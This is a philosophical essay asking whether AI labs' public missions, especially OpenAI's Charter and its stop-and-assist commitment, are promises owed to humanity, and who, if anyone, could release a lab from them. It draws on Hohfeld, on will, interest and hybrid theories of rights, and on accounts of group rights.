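# Promises to all of humanity, and who could release an AI lab from one

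## What AI labs have promised humanity, and what a release would be

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems say their purpose is to serve humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has gone furthest. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is the duty of loyalty that a trustee or a company director owes to the people whose affairs they manage. The person who is owed a duty can ordinarily release the one who owes it, as when a client excuses a lawyer or a lender forgives a debt. It is much less clear who could release a company from a duty to humanity. The answer depends on what a promise is and on who may speak for people who cannot speak for themselves.

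In its Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company intends to build AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". It promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Its most specific promise is "to stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

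Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its version into its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public purpose in that document. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate, which gave the purpose as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions, Anthropic undertakes to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's text is the shortest of the three, stating that its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The legal scholar Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the three and finds their aspirations remarkably similar.

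The phrase "to benefit humanity" identifies the people the work should help. A duty "to humanity" also identifies the party to whom the duty is owed, so OpenAI would wrong humanity by failing in it. A sceptic will object that all of these are statements of aim, and that an aim binds nobody. The discussion below still treats them as promises, in order to ask to whom the labs would owe them and who could end them.

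### How OpenAI reworded its mission

Tax-exempt organisations in the United States file a yearly return that includes a short description of their mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) notes that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption, and collects OpenAI's entries for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Aim | Safety | Financial return |
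|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; share plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018–2019 | As before, without the line on sharing plans | As before | As before |
| 2020 | As before, without "as a whole" | As before | As before |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | As before |
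| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As before | As before |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | No mention | No mention |

The word "safely" therefore appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that it appeared in every filing before the last, but the wordings in the same article show otherwise. Every earlier filing did refer to safe AI in some form, but the 2024 filing does not. It also no longer includes the aim of spreading the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible.

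OpenAI's defence, which Gioino quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, answers that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. OpenAI has a point, because a system that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity, so the shorter mission plausibly still implies some duty of safety. The mission also still includes "the safe development and distribution of such technology" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), an announcement by the Department of Justice in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. But the deletion does make it harder to prove that a board has broken its promise, because a board that has promised only benefit can respond to evidence of harm by arguing that the gains outweigh it.

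OpenAI made each of these changes itself. Nobody consulted humanity, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Whether the changes affected what OpenAI owes, or only how it describes what it owes, depends on who has the power to change a promise.

### Duty, claim, power and immunity

In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several relations that lawyers had confused under the word "right". Four of them matter here, and one small promise can illustrate all four.

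Ruth promises her neighbour Omar that she will drive his mother to the hospital on Friday. Ruth is the promisor, Omar is the promisee, and his mother is the beneficiary, the person the drive would help. Ruth was free to stay at home before she promised, but now she has a directed duty to drive, which means that she owes it to Omar in particular and wrongs him if she breaks it. Omar holds the corresponding claim. For Hohfeld, Ruth's duty and Omar's claim are the same relation described from each side, so a directed duty cannot exist unless someone holds the claim.

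Omar also has a power, meaning that he can change someone's rights or duties by an act of his own. If he tells Ruth on Thursday that his sister will do the driving, her duty is gone. Ruth has no such power over her own duty, and this gives Omar an immunity against her. She can fail to turn up on Friday, but she cannot announce on Thursday that she no longer owes him the trip and thereby make it so. (Whether the mother holds a claim as well is a matter on which theories of rights divide.)

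Omar's message to Ruth is a release, an act by which the holder of a claim, or someone with authority to act for the holder, ends the duty. "Waiver" in law means the same act. If Omar were in a coma, a relative with a power of attorney might be able to release Ruth for him, but the man across the street would lack the authority to do so, however sensible the change of plan.

### Other ways out of a promise

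If Ruth drives on Friday, she has fulfilled her duty. If the hospital cancels the appointment, her duty expires because there is no trip to make. Neither needs Omar's permission. The Charter allows for both. OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if others succeed with its help, and its commitment to assist a rival would expire if OpenAI built AGI first, since that commitment covers only a project that comes close "before we do".

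Suppose instead that Ruth's son breaks his arm on Friday morning and she takes him to a doctor across town. She has done the right thing but broken her promise, which is a justified breach. Omar still had a claim to what she promised, so she owes him an apology and perhaps the taxi fare, neither of which she would owe if he had released her. Similarly, a lab that dropped a commitment because keeping it had become dangerous might have acted well and still owe an explanation to the people it let down.

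Omar might also never mention the missed trip, because he is busy or dislikes quarrels. Ruth would get away with it, but he would not have released her. Silence can sometimes count as consent, but only if the silent person knows what is at stake and could easily have objected. Most people have never heard of OpenAI's Charter, so their silence about it is weak evidence of consent, and so is a regulator's decision not to sue. Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies end up choosing money whenever it conflicts with their missions. If that is right, and the missions are promises, the companies have been breaking those promises without being released from them.

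OpenAI's record most directly raises the last case. Ruth writes to Omar on Thursday, "What I meant was that I'd help your mother get around." If that message changed her duty, she could free herself from any promise by paraphrasing it, and Omar's immunity would not protect him. A promisor can explain an unclear promise or ask the promisee to accept a different one, but rewording alone does neither.

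In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive kept the mission and set out five principles to guide the company's work (Altman, 2026). The principles include neither the sentence about fiduciary duty nor the commitment to assist a rival, and Altman does not mention the Charter. He does commit to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". That would give people notice of a change, which would help Omar find another driver but would not release Ruth from her promise.

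If Ruth had instead said at the start, "I'll drive her unless work calls me in," she would have promised less, and a call from work would have ended her duty under the promise's own terms. OpenAI might say that the Charter was always provisional in this way, since it presents the document as "the strategy we've refined over the past two years", and companies revise strategies. But in the same opening passage OpenAI says the Charter will guide it throughout AGI's development, and nowhere in the text does it reserve a right to amend the document. For sentences that begin "we commit", the non-provisional reading seems more natural, though the provisional one is not absurd.

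### The stop-and-assist commitment

OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, usually called the stop-and-assist commitment, is a better test case than a promise to benefit humanity, which a lab can reconcile with almost any conduct. The stop-and-assist commitment has a condition and a required response, and an outsider could in principle observe OpenAI failing to give that response.

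The promise applies if another value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI must then stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It says it fears that late-stage development will become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

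The Charter does not specify who judges whether a rival is value-aligned, or whose estimate of the odds counts. OpenAI could dispute every part of the condition for a long time. But if its board concluded that a rival met the condition and the company kept competing, OpenAI would clearly be in breach by its own judgement.

The commitment also separates the promisee from the most obvious beneficiary. A rival would gain a great deal from OpenAI's help, and it could turn that help down. But if anyone can release OpenAI from the commitment to stop racing, it does not seem to be the rival, because the reason for stopping is the danger that a race poses to everybody else.

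The commitment probably still stands, though this is unconfirmed. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in August 2026, and no report of its removal is known as of early December. However, Euronews (2026) noticed in April that OpenAI's new principles don't mention stepping aside for another project. The nearest thing in them is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to "collaborate with" governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but a company can collaborate with a rival while still competing with it. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) again presented its work as guided by five core principles. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman write that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress". That is in slight tension with a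 promise to stop competing, but praising competition in general does not withdraw the promise.

A second promise builds on the first. In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before agreeing not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company will publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not settle whether OpenAI must keep publishing the October 2025 text or just whatever text it later puts at that address. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission, but the memorandum has no similar rule for changes to the Charter.

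Campaigners who had fought the restructuring welcomed this part of it. Their coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) treats the return of the Charter as a renewal of the stop-and-assist commitment, but warns that the commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. By September 2026 the coalition also wanted OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that it remains committed, and to describe how it has prepared to act on the commitment (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

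OpenAI made the memorandum with the attorney general, who signed on behalf of the people of California, and the two parties can end it by written consent. That would end an agreement about the Charter, but it would not obviously release OpenAI from any commitment it made to humanity in 2018. Similarly, Omar's claim on Ruth would not lapse just because Ruth had settled matters with her employer.

### The puzzle

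The difficulty can now be set out in steps.

1. The promisee, or someone with authority to act for the promisee, is normally the one who can release a promisor.
2. If the labs' statements are promises to humanity, the promisee is everyone.
3. Everyone cannot answer. Humanity has no membership list, no spokesman and no procedure for deciding, and it includes infants and perhaps people not yet born.
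4. So either someone has authority to answer for everyone, or nobody can release the labs.

Each step of this argument can be challenged. Perhaps people other than the promisee can sometimes release a promisor, or perhaps the real promisee is some smaller group and humanity is only the beneficiary. Someone might also design a vote that counts as humanity's answer. Even if the argument is sound and nobody can release the labs, breaking their promises could still be justified.

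Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". That role sounds like the authority in the fourth step, but only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, choose the attorney general. The authority to protect a claim on someone's behalf also doesn't by itself include the authority to give it up. For example, a guardian who may sue to recover a child's money can't necessarily let the debtor keep it.

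## Will theory and interest theory on who holds a promissory claim

When Ruth promises Omar to drive his mother to the hospital, his mother stands to gain the most. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives her a claim on Ruth. According to the will theory, to hold a claim is to control another person's duty. According to the interest theory, it is to have an interest that grounds the duty or that the duty protects. The theories usually agree about who holds the main claim when one adult promises something to another, since a promisee like Omar can release the promisor and also wants her to keep the promise. They disagree about a promise to everyone, because everyone has an interest in it but nobody seems able to control it.

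### Hart's aged mother

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a promise much like Ruth's in a 1955 essay, which appeared in French as *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?* (Hart, 2011). In return for a favour, a man promises his friend to look after the friend's aged mother while the friend is away. The friend is the promisee and his mother is the beneficiary. Hart holds that the friend, not his mother, has a right to the man's help. If the man neglects her, she may be physically harmed, but he has disregarded her son's right, and her son is the one who can release him.

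Hart explains that we can find out who benefits from a duty by considering what would happen if the promisor did not perform it, and who holds the right by looking at the transaction or relationship that created the duty. He pictures an obligation as a chain that binds one person, while another person holds the far end and can use it as he chooses. The son holds that end because he has the right to performance, even though his mother is the one who benefits from it.

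A transaction of this kind is hard to find behind OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI published it on its website, and humanity did OpenAI no favour in return. A follower of Hart might more easily find a transaction with the donors who paid for OpenAI's early research, or with employees who joined because of its mission. Humanity would then be like the aged mother in Hart's example, and the donors or employees could release OpenAI. The Charter's wording counts against this reading, since OpenAI says there that it owes its duty to humanity. But a promisor cannot give someone control of a duty just by naming them as the one it is owed to.

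### Control as the test of a claim

Kramer opposes the will theory but states it precisely in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025). On this theory, a party holds a claim if and only if it is "competent and authorized to control the existence and enforcement" of the duty. A party is competent if it has the mental and physical abilities to make such choices, and authorised if it has the necessary powers under the law or moral principles. Hart, in his later work, divided this control into three stages. Before a breach, the holder can keep the duty in force or end it. After a breach, she can enforce the duty or let the matter drop. Once a court has ordered a remedy, she can insist on it or waive it. Hart called the holder "a small-scale sovereign". Hillel Steiner, a philosopher who has defended Hart's approach, agrees that merely benefiting from a promise does not give someone a claim.

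Humanity seems to fail the test of competence. Even if morality authorised humanity to release OpenAI from its promise, humanity has no way of choosing whether to do so unless it can somehow become a group agent.

The competence requirement is the most criticized part of the theory. Infants, people with dementia, people in a coma and people not yet born cannot exercise powers, so on the will theory none of them holds a claim. In his 1955 essay, Hart accepted this for babies. He thought it enough to say that mistreating them is wrong, without adding that they have a right against it. Nigel Simmonds, whom Kramer quotes, thinks the theory captures a real difference, since our concern for small children is for their welfare, and some of our duties come to depend on their choices only as they grow up.

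Hart later conceded in a footnote that children can have rights which their parents or other representatives exercise. Wenar (2005), in *The Nature of Rights*, objects that Hart could say this only by suppressing his central idea, that the right-holder is sovereign over the duty. Wenar seems right, because a parent who makes all the choices is the one who is sovereign over the duty.

The other standard objection to the will theory is that it excludes rights that their holders cannot give up. A worker cannot agree to accept less than the legal minimum wage, because if some workers could, others would come under pressure to do the same. On the will theory, the worker therefore has no claim to the minimum wage. Wenar adds that you would have a claim not to have your foot touched with a feather, which you could waive, but no legal claim against torture, which you could not.

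Steiner replies by looking for someone who does have discretion over the duty, such as the official who decides whether to prosecute a torturer. Wenar answers that the right that you not be tortured would then belong to the district attorney. On Steiner's approach, if the attorney general of Delaware could release OpenAI from its promises, the claim would likewise belong to the attorney general, and humanity would merely benefit from it.

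Kramer concedes that these objections beg the question, since a convinced will theorist can accept their conclusions. He intends his own argument to avoid this problem.

1. On the will theory, the holder of a claim must have both a power to end the duty and a power to keep it in existence.
2. Nearly every duty in private law continues by default until someone cancels it.
3. Powers only change legal positions, so if a duty continues by default, nobody has or needs a power to keep it in existence.
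4. So almost nobody holds a claim, even in private law, where will theorists think claims are most at home.

Kramer gives a rare exception, in which a college exercises a power to keep other people's duties in existence. Churchill College in Cambridge has to block its private road at least once a year to keep the public from acquiring a right to use it, so its porters put out traffic cones on Christmas Day.

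A will theorist can escape the argument by rejecting its first step and requiring only "some measure of control" over the duty, which is how Sreenivasan (2005) states the theory in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*. Kramer thinks such moderate versions give up what was distinctive about the will theory. Relaxing the requirement also does not obviously make humanity a claim-holder, because humanity cannot decide to sue OpenAI or to release it.

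### Interests as the test of a claim

The best-known interest-theory definition of a right is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's, which teaching notes from Kharagpur College (2020) quote. On this definition, a being X that can hold rights has one exactly when some part of X's well-being is, all else equal, "a sufficient reason" for placing someone else under a duty. Kramer's version has two conditions. X must belong to the class of potential right-holders, and the duty must inherently protect some aspect of X's situation that is, on balance, typically beneficial for a being like X. He uses "inherently" to mean that nobody could fulfil the duty without affecting X's situation in that way.

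Neither definition includes a power of release, so infants and people in a coma can hold claims, and workers can have a claim to the minimum wage. OpenAI's mission would meet Kramer's first condition, because OpenAI could not ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" without benefiting people. By contrast, OpenAI could not fulfil its stop-and-assist commitment without helping the rival project, but if other developers carried on racing, it could do so without making the public safer. On Kramer's test, the rival may therefore have a better case for a claim than the people the promise was meant to protect.

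Critics of the interest theory say that it implies too many people have claims. In Sreenivasan's example, you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100, and she plans to spend it on her child. If anyone who stands to gain has a claim, then the sister and the child both have one. Hart would give a claim only to the brother. Kramer replies that denying the sister a claim assumes the interest theory is false. But he agrees that there must be some limit, and that a theory that gave a claim to everyone who might benefit would not deserve to be taken seriously.

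In earlier work, Kramer identified who holds a promissory claim by asking whose loss would be enough to prove a breach. Suppose you promised your brother that you would pay your sister £100. If she has not received the money from you, you have broken your promise. If her child has not received a present, you may still have kept it, since your sister could have spent the money on something else. Sreenivasan has two objections. First, if your grandmother dearly wants her grandchildren to do well, her disappointment when your sister goes unpaid seems to prove a breach just as well as your brother's does, yet you promised her nothing. Second, your brother might have released you from the promise, in which case your sister's loss would not prove a breach.

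The second objection is hard to answer, and it applies to the labs too. If someone with the authority to release a lab from its promise had already done so, evidence that the lab has harmed the people it promised to benefit would not show that it broke its promise to them.

Raz's definition is stricter. The child's interest in a present is probably not a sufficient reason for you to have a duty to pay your sister, so the child has no claim. But the definition can also seem too strict, because a journalist's right to protect her sources is weighty even though her personal interest in protecting them may be slight. Raz therefore lets the public's interest in a free press add weight to hers, because protecting her serves the public. Sreenivasan objects that this makes her status as a right-holder a means of helping other people.

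This dispute matters for a promise to everyone. One person's share of the benefits of AGI may be too small to justify holding a company to a burdensome commitment, but the combined shares of eight billion people may be large enough. If Raz can add other people's interests to each person's own, each person may have a strong claim. Otherwise, each claim has to rest on what that person alone stands to lose. Most people would find it easier to show a large enough loss from a catastrophe than from a missed share of new wealth.

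### Hybrid and several-function theories

Sreenivasan's hybrid theory combines the two theories. In its simple version, someone has a claim if she has the power to waive the duty, or if she lacks that power because it is better for her, on balance, not to have it. The brother in his example has a claim because he can release you. A worker has a claim to the minimum wage because she is better off without the power to waive it. The sister and her child ordinarily meet neither condition.

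Sreenivasan then allows for surrogates. If a relative can waive duties for a patient in a coma, and has this power for the patient's sake, the patient still holds the claims and the relative does not. He differs from Steiner on this point. If the attorney general of Delaware could release OpenAI, and had that power for humanity's sake, humanity would still hold the claim. Who holds the claim depends on why the official has the power. Sreenivasan argues that individuals hold claims under the criminal law if public prosecutors control its duties because this best protects individuals, but not if the point is only to keep the administration of justice consistent.

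In a footnote, Sreenivasan suggests a further version for cases where it is best for the claim-holder that no one can waive the duty. This version comes closest to describing a promise from which nobody can release the promisor, but it may not fit the labs. In his final theory, people's control over a duty must match "by design" the amount that is best for them. Nobody designed humanity's inability to release OpenAI. That inability may also not be best for humanity, because people might one day want to change a commitment that had become dangerous to keep.

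Wenar denies that all rights serve a single purpose. He identifies six possible functions of rights: exemption, discretion, authorisation, protection, provision and performance. A claim can protect its holder, provide for her in need, or entitle her to the performance of something like a promise. A power to waive a claim is a separate right that gives its holder discretion and authority. Most promisees have both the claim and the power, but in principle someone could have a claim to performance without a power to waive it.

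Wenar's theory is compatible with humanity having a claim but doesn't show that it has one. He deliberately sets aside what makes a duty owed to one party rather than another, which is the main question about the Charter.

A vague duty to "benefit all of humanity" could correspond to an equally vague claim, although some people may feel that the phrase is too vague to give anybody a claim. Jonker (2017) argues in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity* that claims and directed duties can be general, unspecified or indefinite and still correspond to each other. If this is right, vagueness would make it harder to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise, but it would not show that OpenAI owed the promise to nobody.

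### Why promises bind

Theories of rights cannot show that a lab has made a promise. Sreenivasan's definitions all assume that someone has a duty and specify who holds the corresponding claim. Whether a public statement creates such a duty depends on why promises bind.

In his encyclopedia entry *Promising* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two approaches to promising. Some philosophers think that promising is a social practice, and that we should keep our promises because the practice is useful or because fairness requires us to follow its rules. Others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

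Scanlon takes the second view. As Liberman (2020) summarises it, breaking a promise is wrong because it violates expectations that the promisor has raised in the promisee. *What We Owe to Each Other* gives more exact conditions. The promisor must intentionally lead the promisee to expect something, know that the promisee wants to be assured of it, and act to give that assurance. Both must know all this. These conditions might hold for some employees and officials who read the Charter, but most people have never heard of it, and infants have no expectations about AGI. Scanlon's account therefore supports a promise to OpenAI's audience much better than a promise to humanity.

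On the practice view, it matters less who heard the promise. If OpenAI attracted staff, money and goodwill by making promises that it then broke, it would be taking unfair advantage of other people's willingness to keep theirs. This would be unfair to everyone who upholds the practice of promising, but it would not give them a special claim to a safe and beneficial AGI.

Other philosophers think that promises give the promisee control. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, holds that we promise by communicating an "intention of hereby undertaking an obligation". In his view, promises are valuable because we often want authority over what other people do. If Ruth promises Omar that she will drive, he gains the right to decide whether she has to, which is worth having even if he was already sure she would. Sakharova (2024), in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual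 Relations*, quotes Owens as saying that the promisor's obligation is "to let the promisee decide". A promise to a party that cannot decide anything could not serve this purpose.

Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, also rejects the idea that the force of a promise comes from a social convention. According to Sakharova's report of Shiffrin's later work, a promisor transfers to the promisee some form of her right to decide whether to perform, and the power to release the promisor comes with that right. OpenAI might give up its right to decide whether to keep racing, but a transfer also needs a recipient, and it is not clear that humanity could be one.

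Sakharova argues that philosophers have exaggerated the promisee's control, at least in contract. Under English law, a party who wants to end the other side's duty generally needs a deed or must receive something in exchange. But Sakharova does not extend the argument to moral promises, so it does not affect Omar's power over Ruth.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a promise requires uptake, meaning that the promisee receives and accepts it. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, treats promising as one way of giving one's word. On Thomson's account, a speaker does this by asserting something and inviting the listener to rely on its truth, and she succeeds only if the listener accepts the invitation. Owens also requires acceptance. By this standard, OpenAI has made promises only to people who know about its commitments and have accepted them.

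Raz thinks requiring acceptance may be too strict. Suppose you tell a friend in hospital that you will visit tomorrow, and he says nothing. Raz thinks you have bound yourself even though your friend never accepted. The friend could have released you immediately and did not. This makes a promise to everyone somewhat easier to defend, since nobody would need to collect acceptances from billions of people. But the friend heard the promise and had a chance to refuse it, and most of the people OpenAI named in its Charter have had no such chance.

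### The disagreement premise by premise

The dispute comes down to four premises.

1. OpenAI has made a promise to humanity, and so owes humanity a duty.
2. If OpenAI owes humanity a duty, humanity holds the corresponding claim.
3. A party holds a claim only if it can release the one who owes the duty.
4. Humanity cannot release OpenAI.

These premises cannot all be true, because the first two imply that humanity holds a claim against OpenAI and the last two imply that it does not. Both sides can accept the second premise, Hohfeld's idea that a directed duty and a claim are the same relation.

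A strict will theorist accepts the third and fourth premises and rejects the first. On this view, OpenAI may have tried to promise something to humanity, but it did not succeed, so it owes humanity as such no promissory duty. It could still have made promises to its employees or donors, and could have moral duties not to endanger people.

An interest theorist rejects the third premise. Humanity can have a claim because the promise protects its interests, provided that humanity is the kind of thing that can have claims. If nobody has the authority to act for humanity, the claim exists but nobody can release OpenAI from it. Someone who believes that humanity could act through a representative or a vote would instead reject the fourth premise, and could accept the other three.

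The third premise looks weak as a general principle about rights. It implies that infants have no claim against cruelty, which few people would believe unless they already accepted the will theory. But it is more plausible as a principle about promises. Owens, Shiffrin and Raz all think that a promisee can release the promisor, and on Scanlon's account the promisor must do what she promised unless the promisee consents to her not doing it. Someone who accepts the interest theory for rights in general could therefore still doubt that anyone can make a promise to a party who cannot release them.

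The interest theorist can answer that incapacity doesn't always cancel a promise. If Omar falls into a coma on Thursday, Ruth still owes him the trip. But Omar was able to accept the promise when she made it, and humanity has never been able to accept one. A better comparison is a grandmother who promises a newborn that she will pay for his education. An interest theorist can say that she owes this to the child from the start. A will theorist would say that she made the promise to his parents, or that she owes him nothing until he is old enough to release her. The child will probably grow up and be able to decide, whereas humanity may never have a way to decide.

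If the strict will theorist is right, OpenAI could drop the stop-and-assist commitment without breaking a promise to humanity, though it might still wrong the employees or donors who relied on it. If the interest theorist is right and humanity does have a claim, dropping the commitment without a release would be at best a justified breach.

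## Whether humanity as a group can hold a claim

An interest theorist can accept that a claim exists even if nobody can release it, but someone or something still has to hold it. Individuals can hold claims, but it is less clear whether humanity can hold one as a group.

A group right belongs to a group rather than to its members individually. A nation's right to govern itself, if it has one, is a group right, while a student's right to borrow books from a university library is an individual right that comes with membership. The political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes two conceptions of group rights in *Group Rights*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective conception, the members hold the right together, though none of them holds it alone, and only the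 members need moral standing.

If OpenAI broke a promise to humanity, it would wrong humanity as a single entity on the corporate conception, and about eight billion people jointly on the collective conception.

### Raz's conditions for a joint right

Raz gave the collective conception its most influential form. He holds that a collective right exists when three conditions are met:

1. An interest of human beings justifies placing someone under a duty.
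2. What people have an interest in is a public good, they have this interest because they belong to a group, and the good itself is what they have a right to.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

A public good is available to every member of the group, and one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. Jones gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would not oblige the city to build them, but the interest of all its pedestrians might. The pedestrians need not be organised or have anything in common beyond this interest. Humanity's lack of organisation therefore does not prevent its members from having a joint right of this kind.

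It is harder to say whether the aim "that advanced AI benefits humanity" meets the conditions. People's interest in not being killed or impoverished by AI is strong enough to justify duties of care for anyone who builds it. Their interest in gaining from AI is a weaker ground for duties, since few people think that a company with no charter has a duty to invent AGI for everyone's benefit. A promise may strengthen that ground, because a company that volunteers for a burden can hardly object that others imposed it, but the promise has to be valid to have this effect.

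Only part of the mission meets the requirement of a public good. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, but cheap medical advice and a share of an AI company's profits are not, because the company can give them to some people and withhold them from others.

Protection from catastrophe may not meet the last condition. One person's interest in staying alive is enough to give others a duty not to kill her recklessly, so her right not to die in an AI catastrophe looks like an individual right. Similarly, an industrialist who pollutes a town's air plausibly violates the right of each resident, even though clean air is a public good.

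Burdensome precautions against small risks can meet all three conditions. Suppose OpenAI could lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI accident by one in a million if it gave up its lead to a rival. The benefit to any one person is too small to require a company to do that. But across eight billion people, the same reduction would prevent 8,000 deaths on average, which may well be enough. The stop-and-assist commitment is roughly this kind of promise, so the case that OpenAI owes it to people jointly is stronger than the case that it owes them its whole mission jointly.

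Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, doubts that Raz's conditions ever produce a joint right. Sharing an interest does not create a weightier interest, just as an orchestra playing a single note together only makes that note louder. Sharing can still help to justify a duty, because fulfilling the duty does more good, but it does not follow that the beneficiaries hold the corresponding right jointly. In a class action, for example, it may take many people's combined losses to establish a breach, but each claimant has her own right.

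Preda also compares holding a right jointly to lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where everyone's effort is necessary. On this account, cyclists who jointly had a right to a cycle path would lose it when one of them moved away, which is absurd. But the account seems too strict. Six people can carry a piano together even if five could have managed it, and a joint right could belong to whoever shares the interest at the time. The point about class actions is harder to answer, because it is not obvious what we would lose by saying that each person has a separate right to her share of the protection.

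On the collective conception, people who hold a right jointly cannot hold it against one of themselves, since that person would then have a right against herself. OpenAI avoids this problem because a company is not a human being. But if its chief executive made a personal promise to all of humanity, the chief executive would also be one of the promisees.

### What a decision procedure adds

The corporate conception requires a single entity to hold the right, and the clearest candidates are group agents. Jones summarises the account of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which a group is an agent if it can form beliefs and desires and act on them with a minimum of consistency. It is also a person if it can "perform effectively in the space of obligations", for example by making contracts and holding others to theirs. A firm or a state can do this because its rules determine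 whose votes or signatures count as its decision.

What a group thinks depends on the procedure for combining its members' opinions, as well as on the opinions themselves. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows this with an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether to give a defendant a retrial. The defendant should get one if the trial court used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession.

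| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial court use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did the police force a confession? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should the defendant get a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The defendant gets a retrial if the judges vote on the retrial itself, but not if they vote on each ground separately, because they then reject both grounds. The judges' individual opinions are the same either way, so the court's decision depends on its voting rules.

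A survey of every adult on Earth could produce the same pattern. Suppose a third of people thought the stop-and-assist commitment had become dangerous, another third thought it had become pointless, and the rest thought neither. If either fault would justify a release, two-thirds of people would favour releasing OpenAI, but two-thirds would also reject each reason for doing so. Unlike a state, humanity has no constitution to determine which of these majorities counts, so we could know everyone's opinions and still not know whether humanity had decided to release OpenAI.

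### Crowds, nations and creditors

Humanity, like a crowd, has no officers and no rules. The philosopher Peter French calls a crowd an aggregate and thinks any rights we attribute to it are just the rights of the people in it. The legal theorist Dwight Newman adds that a mere set of people becomes a different set whenever someone joins or leaves. But humanity, unlike a crowd, has lasted for many thousands of years, and many people care whether it continues.

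A nation without a state may therefore be a better comparison. Jones points out that people think of the Kurds as one nation that endures across generations, even though it has no state. If the Kurds have a right to govern themselves as a nation, a group can hold a right without a government to exercise it. Will theorists would deny this, since they think a group needs a decision procedure to hold rights. Other theorists look for members who feel strongly that they belong together and have obligations to one another. Some people feel this about humanity, but probably far fewer than feel it about their nation.

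The law of the sea gives "mankind as a whole" the rights to the minerals of the deep seabed. But lawmakers can give legal rights to any group they choose, so this does not show that humanity can hold a moral claim under a promise.

The creditors of a bankrupt company may be scattered across the world and may never have met, but they still have claims, and bankruptcy law can group them into a class whose majority binds the rest. Each creditor had a claim before the law formed the class, because each had lent the company money or delivered goods to it. OpenAI's Charter names humanity as the class, and most people have had no earlier dealings with OpenAI that could give them claims.

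### Whether humanity can be a promisee

Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, describe a promise to a group that can clearly receive one. In their example, you sign a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme by October, but by late September you have done nothing. The Vice Chancellor telephones to say that you have wronged the university. Oxford can act, its officers accepted your promise, it remains Oxford when its staff change, and someone can complain on its behalf. Humanity seems to lack all of these features.

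1. A promisee must be able to act.
2. A promisee must accept the promise, directly or through an agent.
3. A promisee must remain the same party until the promise falls due.
4. A promisee must have a standpoint from which to complain of a breach.
5. Humanity meets none of these conditions, so nobody can make a promise to it.

**Agency.** Like the will theory, the first premise implausibly implies that infants have no claims. The philosopher Keith Graham similarly points out that groups can fare well or badly, or suffer injustice, without being able to act. Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, accepts that the world's population is not an agent on the leading accounts of group agency, but argues that it can still have duties. Even if a statement of duty is pointless unless it can guide someone, Wringe argues, it can guide someone other than the one who has the duty. If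 small children ought to be quiet in a theatre, their parents must see to it. The need for guidance is even less of a problem for claims, because a claim has to guide only the party that owes the duty, and OpenAI can deliberate.

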